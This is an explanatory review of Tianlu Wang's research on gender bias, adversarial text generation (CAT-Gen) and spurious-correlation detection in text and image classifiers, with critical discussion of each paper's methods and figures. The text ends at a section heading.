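# Tianlu Wang's work on robustness in language models: CAT-Gen and spurious correlations

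## Wang's earlier work on gender bias and the problem of robustness

Tianlu Wang is a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's artificial intelligence laboratory, who studies bias and robustness in models that process text and images. She took a bachelor's degree at Zhejiang University in China and a PhD at the University of Virginia, advised by Vicente Ordóñez Román. She defended her thesis in June 2021 and accepted the post at FAIR, then called Facebook AI Research, according to the Virginia research group's *News and Announcements* page.

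Wang was first author of two papers on why text classifiers fail when irrelevant features of their input change. *CAT-Gen* (2020) presents a generator of test cases for such classifiers. She wrote it during an internship at Google, with Xuezhi Wang and six other Google researchers, and it appeared in November 2020 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) looks for the words that mislead a classifier. She wrote it with Rohit Sridhar and Diyi Yang of the Georgia Institute of Technology and, again, Xuezhi Wang. It came out in July 2022 in the Findings of NAACL, the North American computational linguistics conference.

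On her homepage, Wang describes "a broad interest in exploring topics concerning fairness, robustness and accountability". In *Data Science Fellows’ Research Cracking the Code*, a 2019 University of Virginia article about a project on bias in job interviews, she named fairness and accountability but not robustness. In *About Tianlu*, an undated profile from the same university, written while she was a doctoral student, she listed all three and looked forward to more work on fairness.

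### A classifier that reads "Spielberg" as praise

A classifier can learn to label film reviews positive or negative from a collection of labelled reviews in which the name Spielberg appears mostly in favourable ones. Ordinary training teaches the classifier to rely on any word that helps predict the label, whether the word expresses praise or only appears alongside it, so the classifier learns to treat the name as praise. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a reviewer calls Spielberg a great spinner of yarns but adds that "this time he just didn't do it for me", and the model predicts a positive review.

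The name "Spielberg" is a spurious correlation, or shortcut, which is a feature that goes with a label in the training data without determining it. A token is a word or piece of a word as the model reads it, and a genuine token does bear on the label, as "terrible" does in a review. A year earlier, *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) had used "spielberg" and "animated" as examples of shortcuts, and "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" as examples of genuine signs of praise. Human annotators decided whether a word was genuine by judging whether, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label. Shortcuts can carry more weight than genuine words, as in one of the paper's comparisons, where "seagal", the name of an actor known for martial-arts films, had a larger weight than "failure".

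The Spielberg sentence is an ambiguous example because it also contains "great", which Wang and her co-authors elsewhere count as genuine, and either word could have tipped the prediction. One could test this by replacing Spielberg's name with an unknown director's and running the classifier again. If the prediction changed, that would show it had depended on the name.

Swaps of this kind measure robustness, which is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Suppose a critic pans a film by an unknown director and the classifier correctly answers "negative". If replacing the director's name with Spielberg's flips the answer to "positive", the new text is an adversarial example, meaning an input altered so that the model errs although the correct label stays the same. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, $x$ is the original text,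 $y$ its task label and $f(x)$ the classifier's prediction. The attacker looks for a text $x'$ that has the same label, $(x, y) \rightarrow (x', y)$, but a different prediction, $f(x) \neq f(x')$.

That last condition is the hardest to meet. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" also flips the prediction, but it flips the correct label too, so the classifier hasn't made a mistake. The classifier's output doesn't show whether the correct label stayed the same, so someone has to read the texts or assume it did.

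Before *CAT-Gen*, Wang had spent several years on a feature for which the assumption is fairly easy to defend, namely gender.

### Cooks, physicians and pronouns

Wang was second author, after Jieyu Zhao, of *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), which opened this line of work and won the best long paper award at EMNLP 2017. Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied models that label photographs. One of their datasets, imSitu, pairs each image with an activity and the people and objects involved. The cook was a man in 33% of the training images of cooking and a woman in the rest, but the trained model labeled the cook as a man only 16% of the time.

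The paper's abstract describes cooking as "over 33% more likely" to involve women, a disparity the model amplifies to 68%. Both figures are gaps in percentage points (about 67 against 33, then 84 against 16). Women were therefore twice as frequent as men in the training data and about five times as frequent in the model's predictions.

The model scored activity and person jointly, so signs of cooking could raise the score for "woman" when the picture gave only weak evidence of the person's gender. This resembles the Spielberg example, with cooking in place of "Spielberg" and "woman" in place of "positive". Cooking was a striking case, since the average shift across all activities on the development images was 5 percentage points, rising to 7.2 for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the training examples.

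Zhao and colleagues corrected the trained model's predictions without changing the model. Their algorithm labels the whole test set, compares the share of men in each activity with the share in the training data, adjusts the scores wherever the two differ by more than five points, and repeats the process for up to 100 rounds. On the test sets, this cut average bias amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But because the algorithm aimed to match the training data's proportions, a perfect correction would still have shown women cooking twice as often as men.

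The next paper, again with Zhao as first author and Wang as second, comes closest to the later work on robustness. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test for coreference resolution, the task of working out which phrases in a text refer to the same person or thing. In a typical sentence, "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients," the pronoun refers to the physician, and it still would if "he" were changed to "she". A version is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun matches the gender that dominates the occupation, according to labour statistics, and anti-stereotypical if it does not. If a system resolves the pro-stereotypical version correctly but fails on the other, the anti-stereotypical version is an adversarial example in which gender is the feature that should not matter.

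WinoBias has 3,160 sentences covering 40 occupations. Half of them, like the physician sentence, require knowledge of the world to resolve, while the rest can be resolved from grammar. The researchers tested a system with hand-written rules, one with statistical features and a neural network. All three did better on pro-stereotypical sentences, by an average of 21.1 points of F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed links and false ones. The six gaps in that average ranged from 10.6 to 39.2 points. A concurrent study by Rachel Rudinger and colleagues, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), also found systematic gender bias in three systems, using sentence pairs that differ only in the pronoun's gender.

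One source of the gap was OntoNotes, the training corpus, where over 80% of the entities headed by a gendered pronoun are male. The remedy was data augmentation, which here meant a second copy of the corpus with every gender reversed:

1. A program replaces names with neutral codes, the same code throughout a document, because a name like "John" would give the original gender away.
2. Crowd workers go through phrases from the corpus, mark those that indicate a gender, and rewrite them for the other one.
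3. The researchers extract replacement rules from the edits, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". Where "her" could become "him" or "his", the part of speech decides.
4. The rules run over the whole corpus, so that "John went to his house" becomes "E1 went to her house".
5. The system trains on the original and the swapped copy together.

After this, an occupation appears with "he" as often as with "she", so the pronoun's gender no longer helps to predict the link. The neural system's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, were a second source of bias, and the researchers replaced them with debiased ones. On the development sentences that need world knowledge, the system's gap was originally 26.6 points. With names coded, the new embeddings alone reduced the gap to 7.9, augmentation alone to 5.9, and the two together to 1.1.

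On the test set, for the same type of sentence, the neural system's anti-stereotypical score rose from 47.7 to 60.3 while its pro-stereotypical score fell from 74.9 to 62.4. The average stayed at 61.3 because the system lost the points it had gained from the stereotype on half of the sentences. On sentences where grammar gives the answer, the average dropped from 82.9 to 78.2. The rule-based system, the most biased of the three, kept its gaps of 34.5 and 21.2 points because it is not trained and so cannot be retrained. The abstract's claim to remove the bias of "these systems" therefore holds for two of the three.

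Zhao and colleagues end by describing their methods as ways to make models "more robust to spurious, gender-biased cues". They wrote this two years before *CAT-Gen*, and Wang's later papers use the same vocabulary. Zhao and Wang followed up in 2019 with a study of ELMo, a model whose embedding for a word depends on the sentence around it. The abstract, on the ACL Anthology page *Tianlu Wang*, reports that a coreference system built on ELMo inherited the bias, and that this bias too could be eliminated on WinoBias.

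### What balancing the data failed to fix

Gender swapping equalises how often each gender appears with each label. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), Wang's first paper on gender bias as first author, tested the same idea on images and got a much worse result. She presented it at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019. The paper began with a new measure, leakage. Wang and her colleagues trained one classifier to guess the gender of the person in an image from the image's correct labels alone, such as "plate" or "cooking", and another to guess it from a model's predictions. With equal numbers of men and women, blind guessing is right 50% of the time.

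To compare the model fairly with the dataset, they also flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. Bias amplification is the difference $\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$, where $\lambda_M(a)$ is the leakage of a model with accuracy $a$ and $\lambda_D(a)$ is the leakage of the randomly flipped labels at the same accuracy. They then discarded images until men and women appeared about equally often with every label, and trained the model again. COCO, in the table, is a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object.

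| Training data | Leakage from correct labels (%) | Leakage from model (%) | Leakage expected at model's accuracy (%) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.72 | 70.46 | 60.53 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15 | 63.22 | 52.85 | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original | 68.26 | 76.93 | 56.46 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99 | 74.83 | 53.20 | 21.63 |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender. The models' predictions still revealed a good deal about it, although none of the models was trained to predict gender, and amplification did not fall.

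Wang and colleagues suggest that the models picked up unlabelled features. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking images. A model may then associate children with cooking. If children also appear more often with women across the dataset, the model will label women as cooking too often. This explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture, and the paper has no experiment that also labels and balances children. Balancing also shrank the COCO training set from 22,826 images to 6,156, and the model's F1 fell from 53.75 to 42.89.

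To reduce amplification, they added a critic, a small classifier that tries to predict gender from the network's intermediate representation of an image, and trained the network to do its task while making the critic fail. The paper calls this adversarial debiasing because the two networks compete, but it involves no adversarial examples. On COCO, amplification fell from 9.93 to 4.57 with a loss of 1.2 points of F1, and on imSitu it fell from 20.47 to 6.63 with a loss of 2.3 points. They also used the new measure to test the correction from *Men Also Like Shopping*, which matches the proportions of men and women in the output. Amplification went from 12.85 to 13.15, so gender was still as easy to guess as before.

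*Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which Wang led during an internship at Salesforce Research, examines Hard Debias, a standard procedure for reducing gender bias in word embeddings. Hard Debias subtracts the embedding of "girl" from that of "boy", does the same for nine other pairs, and takes the main direction these differences share as the direction of gender. For each neutral word, such as "doctor", it then removes the part of the embedding that lies along that direction.

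The method depends on finding the right direction, and Wang and her co-authors suspected that word frequency was distorting it. To check, they duplicated the sentences containing "boy" in a training corpus and computed the embeddings again. This changed the word's frequency but not its contexts. The length of the difference between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angle to the other differences also changed.

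Wang and colleagues removed a frequency direction from the word embeddings before removing the gender direction. To choose the frequency direction, they tried removing each of the main directions of the embedding space in turn. After each removal, they applied Hard Debias and used a clustering program to sort 500 male-leaning and 500 female-leaning words into two groups. They kept the direction whose removal left the groups closest to a random mix of male- and female-leaning words.

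The double procedure improved on Hard Debias, but not equally on every test. Clustering recovered the gender lean of the 1,000 most biased words 68.1% of the time after Hard Debias and 59.5% after the double procedure. That comparison favors the new method, because Wang and colleagues had used the same kind of clustering to choose which direction to remove. WinoBias is a better test because it played no part in that choice. On its sentences that need world knowledge, a coreference system had a gap of 29.0 points with the original embeddings, 19.7 after Hard Debias and 7.7 after the double procedure. On a standard test of word associations, the two procedures scored nearly the same.

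Researchers are still working on the side effects of such corrections. *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”* (Ouyang, 2026) describes WRING, a technique meant to avoid the new biases that existing debiasing methods can create in image models. In an example from that work unrelated to gender, one model favoured corgis in response to "loyal dogs".

In all of Wang's papers on gender bias, the researchers knew from the start which feature should not matter and could write word pairs or replacement rules for it. There is no such ready-made list for film directors. *CAT-Gen* still requires the user to name the irrelevant feature in advance. It gives gender as one possible choice, but its experiments use the product category of a review.

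## CAT-Gen: changing an irrelevant attribute to test a classifier

A common way to attack a text classifier is to replace words with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. TextFooler, by Di Jin and colleagues, and an earlier attack by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues call NL-adv, both work this way. They look for synonyms among words with similar embeddings, and the results can be clumsy or change the meaning. In one example from *CAT-Gen*, TextFooler changes "relaxing on his day off" to "relaxing on his nowadays off". In another, two men who are friends become three men who are "dudes".

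Other attacks alter a sentence's internal representation and use a network to turn the result back into words. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated text from real text. The output can stray far from the input's meaning. Wang and her co-authors give an example in which a sentence about two friends waiting for a family becomes "the two workers are married".

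CAT-Gen, short for Controlled Adversarial Text Generation, is meant to produce natural sentences that differ from the original by more than a word or two but stay close to it in meaning. It rewrites a text by changing a controllable attribute, which the user assumes has no effect on the task label. In the experiments, the attribute is the category of product under review and the label is the reviewer's sentiment, positive or negative. For example, a review of a kitchen knife becomes a review of a phone case, and a robust classifier should give both the same label.

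### Copying, changing the category, searching

The generator has an encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into a sentence. A small network called the projector converts the name of a category into 256 more numbers, $c$, which the decoder also receives. A separate attribute classifier predicts a review's category from its text.

First, the encoder and decoder learn to copy. Given a review $s_a$ from category $a$, the decoder predicts each token from the ones before it, and training minimises the loss

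$$\ell_{c,z} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_a^t \mid s_a^{<t};\, c, z)$$

where $s_a^t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_a^{<t}$ stands for all earlier tokens. The loss is low when the decoder gives a high probability to every token of the original. Meanwhile, the attribute classifier learns to recognise categories from a separate set of reviews.

Next, the decoder learns to change the category. The projector turns a new category $a'$ into a new code $c'$, while $z$ still comes from the original review. There is no collection of knife reviews paired with phone-case versions of themselves, so the attribute classifier supplies the training signal instead. Training adjusts the decoder until the attribute classifier recognises the new category in its output:

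$$\ell_{c',z} = -\mathbb{E}_{p(c')p(z)}\left[\log q_A(c' \mid D_\tau(c', z))\right]$$

Here $D_\tau(c', z)$ is the decoder's output, $q_A$ is the attribute classifier's probability for the new category, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over categories and reviews. The attribute classifier stays frozen because otherwise training could lower the loss by making it predict the new category regardless of the text.

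This step needs gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the decoder. A decoder normally outputs the most probable word at each position, and a small change usually leaves that word the same, so the loss provides no useful gradient. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the attribute classifier soft embeddings, which blend the embeddings of all candidate words in proportion to their probabilities. If, for example, the decoder gives "knife" 60% and "case" 40%, a slight shift towards "case" changes the blend and so changes the loss. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings the blend closer to a single word. Training could be unstable, and the decoder sometimes repeated its input. Tuning the temperature carefully and keeping the projector small helped.

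The last stage is a search. CAT-Gen writes a version of the review for every other category, runs the sentiment classifier on each, and keeps the version with the highest cross-entropy loss. With $y$ as the original review's label, the chosen category is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a' \neq a}\left[-\log p(y \mid s_{a'})\right]$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a positive knife review has a phone version and a book version. The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 for the phone version and 0.30 for the book version. The losses are $-\ln 0.70 \approx 0.36$ and $-\ln 0.30 \approx 1.20$, so the search picks the book version. The classifier gives "negative" a higher probability than "positive" for that version, so the attack counts as a success.

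*CAT-Gen* lists this search as a stage of training, but as described it only chooses among finished texts, and the sentiment classifier doesn't affect how the decoder writes. The search requires only the classifier's probabilities. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, list the method as white-box, their term for attacks with access to a model's parameters. That label looks too strict. TextFooler relies on the same kind of probabilities, and Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, class it as black-box.

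Wang and her co-authors experimented on Amazon reviews of at most 25 tokens from ten product categories. They trained the attribute classifier on 60,000 reviews per category, balanced by sentiment so that category and sentiment would be easier to separate, and the sentiment classifier on another 160,000 reviews. Both were wordCNNs, a fairly simple type of network that detects informative short sequences of words. The sentiment classifier scored 91.9% on the original test set.

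The classifier's accuracy on rewritten reviews fell as the search covered more categories, but the plot only spans about 90% down to 78%. Most rewritten reviews therefore did not fool the classifier, even with the search. The later experiments on transfer and retraining use held-out sets of 1,000 texts that fooled it.

### Does the sentiment survive the rewrite?

Wang and colleagues describe their attributes as "label-invariant by definition", but they report no check by human readers. An alternative abstract on Google's research site includes a stronger claim, "better task-label invariance guarantees", which is missing from the published abstract. The method does not guarantee invariance. The first loss rewards copying and the second rewards a change of category, but neither measures sentiment.

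The knife review shows how hard it is to tell whether an attack is fair. The original praises an "amazing knife" that the writer "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife". The generated version praises an "amazing case" for an iPhone, then says "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle". The classifier labeled the first positive and the second negative. A human reader would probably still call the second one positive because of "amazing", so this may be a fair attack. But the generator also changed "switched" to "problem", a word associated with complaints rather than phones.

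The paper's other two showcase examples are worse. When a negative book review becomes a kitchen review, "lacking in good directions" turns into "covered in good directions", which reverses the criticism. The review still says "not as helpful as i wanted", so it is mixed at best. When a positive review of a mystery becomes a clothing review, "not as predictable as some" becomes "not as predictable as pictured". Being unpredictable is good in a mystery but a defect in a shirt. This example challenges the assumption that category is irrelevant to sentiment, because whether words praise or criticize can depend on what they describe. A balanced dataset ensures that clothing reviews are no more negative than mystery reviews, but the same sentence can still be praise in one category and a complaint in the other.

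The search probably makes this worse, because it picks whichever of the nine rewrites of a positive review the classifier scores as most negative. If one of them really has become negative, a good classifier will score it that way, and the search will select it and count a correct prediction as an error. In the worked example above, the 0.30 could mean that the classifier got the book version wrong or that the book version was in fact negative.

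A human check of *CAT-Gen*'s examples would have taken little work. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019), an earlier paper on generated attacks, had workers label the sentiment of 100 successful attacks, and 94.6% of their labels matched the original. *AdvExpander* (2020), which attacks by adding text, came out a month after *CAT-Gen* and included a human check of 200 examples from each of two datasets. People labelled its examples about as accurately as the originals, but on a dataset of paired questions their accuracy fell to 71.5% for TextFooler's examples.

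Synonym swapping has the same weakness, as other researchers have documented. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on classifiers, includes one that replaces "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people whether such edits preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". Edits from the TextFooler attack averaged 3.28, and those from NL-adv averaged 2.70. When Morris, Lifland and colleagues tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed that its edits preserved meaning, its success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. Xu and colleagues wrote that the attacks in their own study "cheat" by flipping the sentiment of the original. Neither study included CAT-Gen, so there is no comparable figure for it.

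### Diversity, fluency and transfer

*CAT-Gen* compares the three methods on how much their texts differ from the originals, how fluent the texts are, and how well they work against classifiers other than the one they were generated to attack.

| Measure (lower is better for the attacker) | TextFooler | NL-adv | CAT-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 overlap with the original | 68.9 | 64.3 | 38.8 |
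| Perplexity, model trained on Google Billion Words | 1853.7 | 964.3 | 729.5 |
| Perplexity, model trained on WikiText-103 | 1805.4 | 1188.5 | 868.7 |
| Perplexity, model trained on WMT news | 336.7 | 479.9 | 358.9 |
| Accuracy of the retrained wordCNN (%) | 84.7 | 82.9 | 49.3 |
| Accuracy of a WordLSTM (%) | 85.6 | 80.5 | 51.5 |

BLEU-4 counts the runs of up to four words that two texts share. Wang and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of diversity, and CAT-Gen clearly rewrites more of each review than the other two methods do. But an unrelated sentence would score close to zero and so count as more diverse than the output of all three methods. Losing or reversing the reviewer's opinion would also lower the score. High overlap doesn't prove that two texts share a meaning either, since Xu and colleagues found that one attack had high BLEU scores but produced poor paraphrases.

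Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so fluent text should have a low score. CAT-Gen has the lowest perplexity on two of the three models, but TextFooler scores lower on the third (336.7 against 358.9). The paper claims better fluency without mentioning this exception. TextFooler has by far the highest perplexity of the three methods on the first model and the lowest on the third, so the ranking depends heavily on which model does the scoring. The paper also gives no scores for the original reviews, which would show how well these models predict ordinary Amazon prose. The fluency result does not depend on the labels, since a text can be fluent whatever its sentiment. But it is little evidence that the generated text makes sense. In one of the paper's illustrations, a review of a game becomes "i will play this pan for hours at a time".

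The most striking result is how well CAT-Gen's attacks transferred to newly trained networks. For each method, the researchers collected 1,000 attacks that had fooled the wordCNN, then retrained the same type of network and tested it on those texts. The new network classified 84.7% of the TextFooler attacks correctly, but only 49.3% of the CAT-Gen attacks. About half of the CAT-Gen attacks therefore still worked, compared with 15% for TextFooler and 17% for NL-adv. The paper correctly describes CAT-Gen as having the highest transferability, but mistakenly explains this in brackets as the "lowest attack success rate", when its success rate was the highest. The numbers are consistent, and a WordLSTM, which reads a text word by word, gave nearly the same result.

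The gap may be partly due to how the methods choose their texts. Xu and colleagues inspected TextFooler's examples and found that it changes as few words as possible and stops just past the decision boundary, where the prediction flips. A slightly different classifier has a slightly different boundary, so the attack fails. CAT-Gen's search instead picks the version with the highest loss, which should tend to put its texts further past the boundary.

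Changed labels would produce the same pattern, because if a rewritten review really has become negative, every competent classifier will label it negative and the experiment will count them all as wrong. Two separately trained networks disagreed with the assigned label on about half of the CAT-Gen texts. They may share a weakness, or they may have classified many of those texts correctly. The same doubt applies to only about 15% of the TextFooler texts. CAT-Gen's advantage in transfer is therefore the result that most needs a human check. Even 100 hand-labelled texts would show roughly how much of that advantage is real.

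### Retraining on the attacks

Adversarial training means retraining a model with adversarial examples added to its training data. Wang and colleagues split each method's examples into a training set and a held-out test set, then tested every retrained classifier on all three kinds of attack. The figures here are accuracies in percent, so higher is better.

| Tested on | Trained on original data only | Trained with TextFooler examples | Trained with NL-adv examples | Trained with CAT-Gen examples |
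|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 91.9 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| TextFooler attacks | 84.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 84.4 |
| NL-adv attacks | 82.9 | 88.6 | 94.6 | 83.4 |
| CAT-Gen attacks | 49.3 | 52.7 | 51.2 | 92.5 |

Training on CAT-Gen examples raised accuracy on CAT-Gen attacks from 49.3% to 92.5%, with no loss on ordinary reviews. It barely changed accuracy on the other two attacks, from 84.7% to 84.4% on TextFooler and from 82.9% to 83.4% on NL-adv. The paper reports that the classifier "maintains high accuracy on baseline attacks", but its accuracy on them was already high before this training. Training on examples from either of these two synonym methods helped a little more against the other. TextFooler examples raised accuracy on NL-adv by 5.7 points, and NL-adv examples raised accuracy on TextFooler by 1.7. The table therefore shows that training on CAT-Gen examples made the classifier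 robust to CAT-Gen, but doesn't show that it made the classifier robust to irrelevant changes in general.

Even the rise to 92.5% has more than one explanation. With only two labels, a successful attack always carries the label opposite to the original classifier's prediction. A retrained classifier could therefore score well through another shortcut, recognising text in CAT-Gen's style and reversing its answer, without getting better at judging sentiment. If rewriting had changed the true label of some reviews, the classifier would also learn to call some negative reviews positive. The steady score on ordinary reviews suggests that any such damage was limited to text resembling the generator's. If the retrained classifier were run on the rewrites that the original had labelled correctly, a drop in accuracy would point to reversal, but Wang and her co-authors report no such test.

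### What later researchers made of generated attacks

The surveys that describe CAT-Gen mostly take its assumption as given. Goyal and colleagues repeat that a product category "cannot change the sentiment of a review". Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) are more careful in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, whose first author, Xuezhi Wang, also co-wrote *CAT-Gen*. They list the method among sentence-level attacks and give a general warning that an attack may change the correct label. They also cite evidence that models may fail to generalise to unseen kinds of attack, as the adversarial-training table shows on a small scale.

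Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had just published evidence for the warning in *Adversarial GLUE*. They applied 14 attack methods, including TextFooler but not CAT-Gen, to standard language tasks and had people label the results. At least four of five annotators agreed on the original label in only about 10% of the examples.

Jilin Chen and Alex Beutel, who also co-wrote *CAT-Gen*, later helped test whether generated attacks prepare a classifier for human attackers in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023). The study used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People had written attacks in successive rounds, and a classifier trained on the first round scored 32.5% on the second and 29.4% on the third. Adding TextFooler's versions of the first-round attacks to the training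 data changed these scores to 27.9% and 30.3%. Adding text from a generator that imitated the human attackers raised them to 43.4% and 39.9%.

In the same study, the researchers rated 100 examples from each method and found correct labels on 51% of TextFooler's and 78% of those from their best generator. A simpler generator of theirs had only 39% correct labels, but training on its examples still raised accuracy to 39.1% and 40.2%. Wrong labels do not by themselves make training examples useless, so CAT-Gen's examples could be good training data even if many of their labels are wrong. To confirm this, training on them would have to improve accuracy against attacks that people wrote. Sinha and colleagues did not try CAT-Gen, although they cite it as part of an "under-explored" approach that changes everything in a text except what determines the label.

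CAT-Gen's generator is more outdated than its idea. It needed its own encoder, decoder and training procedure to produce 25-token reviews of uneven quality, while a current language model can write a phone-case version of a knife review on request. Checking whether the altered text keeps its original label is still difficult. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for testing whether text classifiers depend on shortcuts, uses language models to produce altered texts. It measured how well such models could judge whether the correct label had stayed the same, using 1,350 human-labelled inference examples. Gemini Flash, the better of the two models compared, was right 81.6% of the time. An automatic check of that quality would catch many bad examples but misjudge nearly one in five of the examples it checked.

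*DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of altered texts and images, uses a stricter procedure. Two language models answer each altered text question without seeing the correct answer, and both must get it right. A third model compares the original and edited requests, and a person then makes the final decision on every altered text. Human review is needed because a model may reject a text either because the edit changed the correct label or because the attack caused the model to make an error. Filtering by models alone would tend to discard the attacks that fool every model, the ones testers most want to keep.

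Even with better generators and checks, someone would still have to choose an attribute in advance. Wang and colleagues named this as the next problem in their closing remarks and hoped that a model could find the irrelevant attributes automatically.

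## Finding and masking the words a classifier wrongly relies on

In their 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues automatically search for words that mislead a trained classifier. Unlike CAT-Gen, this method doesn't require anyone to name the irrelevant feature first. They score every token by how much it seems to matter to the classifier, which picks out both genuine and spurious words. Then they try to filter out the genuine ones by comparing two datasets and by swapping words for similar ones.

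They built their classifiers on BERT, a transformer model that Google released in 2018. A transformer represents each token by mixing in information from the other tokens, and an attention score is the weight a token gets in that mix.

### Scoring, comparing and swapping

BERT puts a special marker at the start of every text, and the classifier predicts the label from the marker's final representation. Wang and colleagues record how much attention each token gets in the last layer when BERT computes that representation. They multiply this by the probability of the predicted label and make the result negative if the label is "negative". For example, if "Spielberg" gets an attention score of 0.20 in a review that the classifier labels positive with a probability of 0.90, the name scores 0.18 for that review.

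They then average each token's scores over its occurrences and divide by the total for all tokens, which gives a share $I_t$. The final score is

$$\hat{I}_t = \log(I_t) - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_t)}$$

where $c_t$ is the number of times the token occurs. The second term penalises rare tokens, which can get a high average by accident. With $\lambda = 8$ and natural logarithms, the penalty is 5.8 for a token that occurs 3 times and 1.2 for one that occurs 1,000 times. Because the scores are logarithms, the rare token needs a share about 100 times as large to rank level with the common one. The paper compares values of 4, 6, 8 and 10 for $\lambda$ without naming a default, and describes the method as "not very sensitive" to the choice. Neighbouring values do give similar results, but the top 50 tokens for 4 and for 10 overlap by only 56%.

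The formula also cannot score every word. A word that occurs mainly in reviews classified as negative has a negative average, so its share has the opposite sign to that of a word like "terrific". One of the two shares is therefore negative, and its logarithm is undefined. The paper gives no rule for this case, although ranking the words for each label separately would avoid it. Its sample of top-scoring words from film and restaurant reviews includes "terrific", "heartfelt" and "Awesome" but no words of criticism.

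The second step assumes that genuine words are useful in every domain, while shortcuts tend to belong to one. Wang and colleagues run the same classifier on two datasets, rescale each set of word scores to between 0 and 1, and subtract one set from the other. If "good" scores 0.95 on film reviews and 0.93 on restaurant reviews, the difference is 0.02. If "Spielberg" scores 0.90 and 0.20, the difference is 0.70, and the name moves to the top of the list of suspected shortcuts for film reviews.

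Wang and her colleagues trained one classifier on 67,349 film-review sentences from SST-2 and ran it on those sentences and on Yelp restaurant reviews. They trained another on 80,000 Amazon reviews of kitchen products and used it to compare kitchen reviews with electronics reviews. Words such as "burgers" and "pancakes" appear among the Yelp shortcuts, but the first classifier was trained on film reviews, so it can't have learned from Yelp's labels to link pancakes with praise.

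The second step flags a word like "delicious" as a suspect because it is common in restaurant reviews and rare elsewhere, even though it does signal praise. The third step is meant to remove such words from the list of suspects. For each suspect, the program collects similar words from a set of word embeddings adjusted for finding synonyms, from the dictionary database WordNet and from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. It replaces the suspect with these words in every sentence where it appears and measures the classifier's accuracy again. Replacing "delicious" with "tasty" should change little, but replacing "bread" with "loaf" turned one prediction from negative to positive, and replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" turned another from positive to negative. The program removes suspects whose replacement barely affects accuracy.

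This resembles the synonym attacks that CAT-Gen was meant to improve on, and it has some of their faults ("keep loaf I made fresh"). Comparing accuracies can also miss a shortcut. If a swap corrects ten predictions and makes ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though all twenty depended on the word. Counting changed predictions would catch this.

### What the annotators confirmed

No list of known shortcuts exists to check the results against, so Wang and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences that contained it. Three people judged every word. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.72. The table shows the proportion of the top 50 words that annotators confirmed as shortcuts after each step.

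| Dataset | After scoring | After comparing datasets | After swapping words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The later steps clearly help, but annotators considered two thirds of the words on the final film list genuine. The list for kitchen reviews was already perfect before any swapping. It is full of brands and objects, such as "Cuisinart" and "utensils", which clearly don't express opinions.

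The annotators judged only whether a word determines the sentiment. They could not see whether the classifier relied on it, so an irrelevant word that the classifier ignored would still count as a confirmed shortcut if it reached the list. Evidence that the classifier relied on a word has to come from the attention scores and the swaps. These figures also don't measure how many shortcuts the method missed.

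Wang and colleagues also tested how many known spurious words their method could recover. They used a dataset of biographies that Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) had made for *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, in which a classifier must tell surgeons from other physicians. Over 80% of the surgeons were men. Pruthi and colleagues strengthened the link between gender and occupation by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, and they listed the gender words that a classifier should not use. Of 12 such words, six were in the method's top 10, along with "reviews", "been", "favorite" and "practices", and nine were in its top 50.

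That is a good result for a method that did not have the list of gendered words. In Wang's earlier work on gender bias, the researchers supplied those words. But this was an easy case, because the researchers had deliberately made gender unusually predictive. The paper also mentions no second set of biographies for the comparison step, so it is unclear whether the full procedure produced the result.

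### Masking the words

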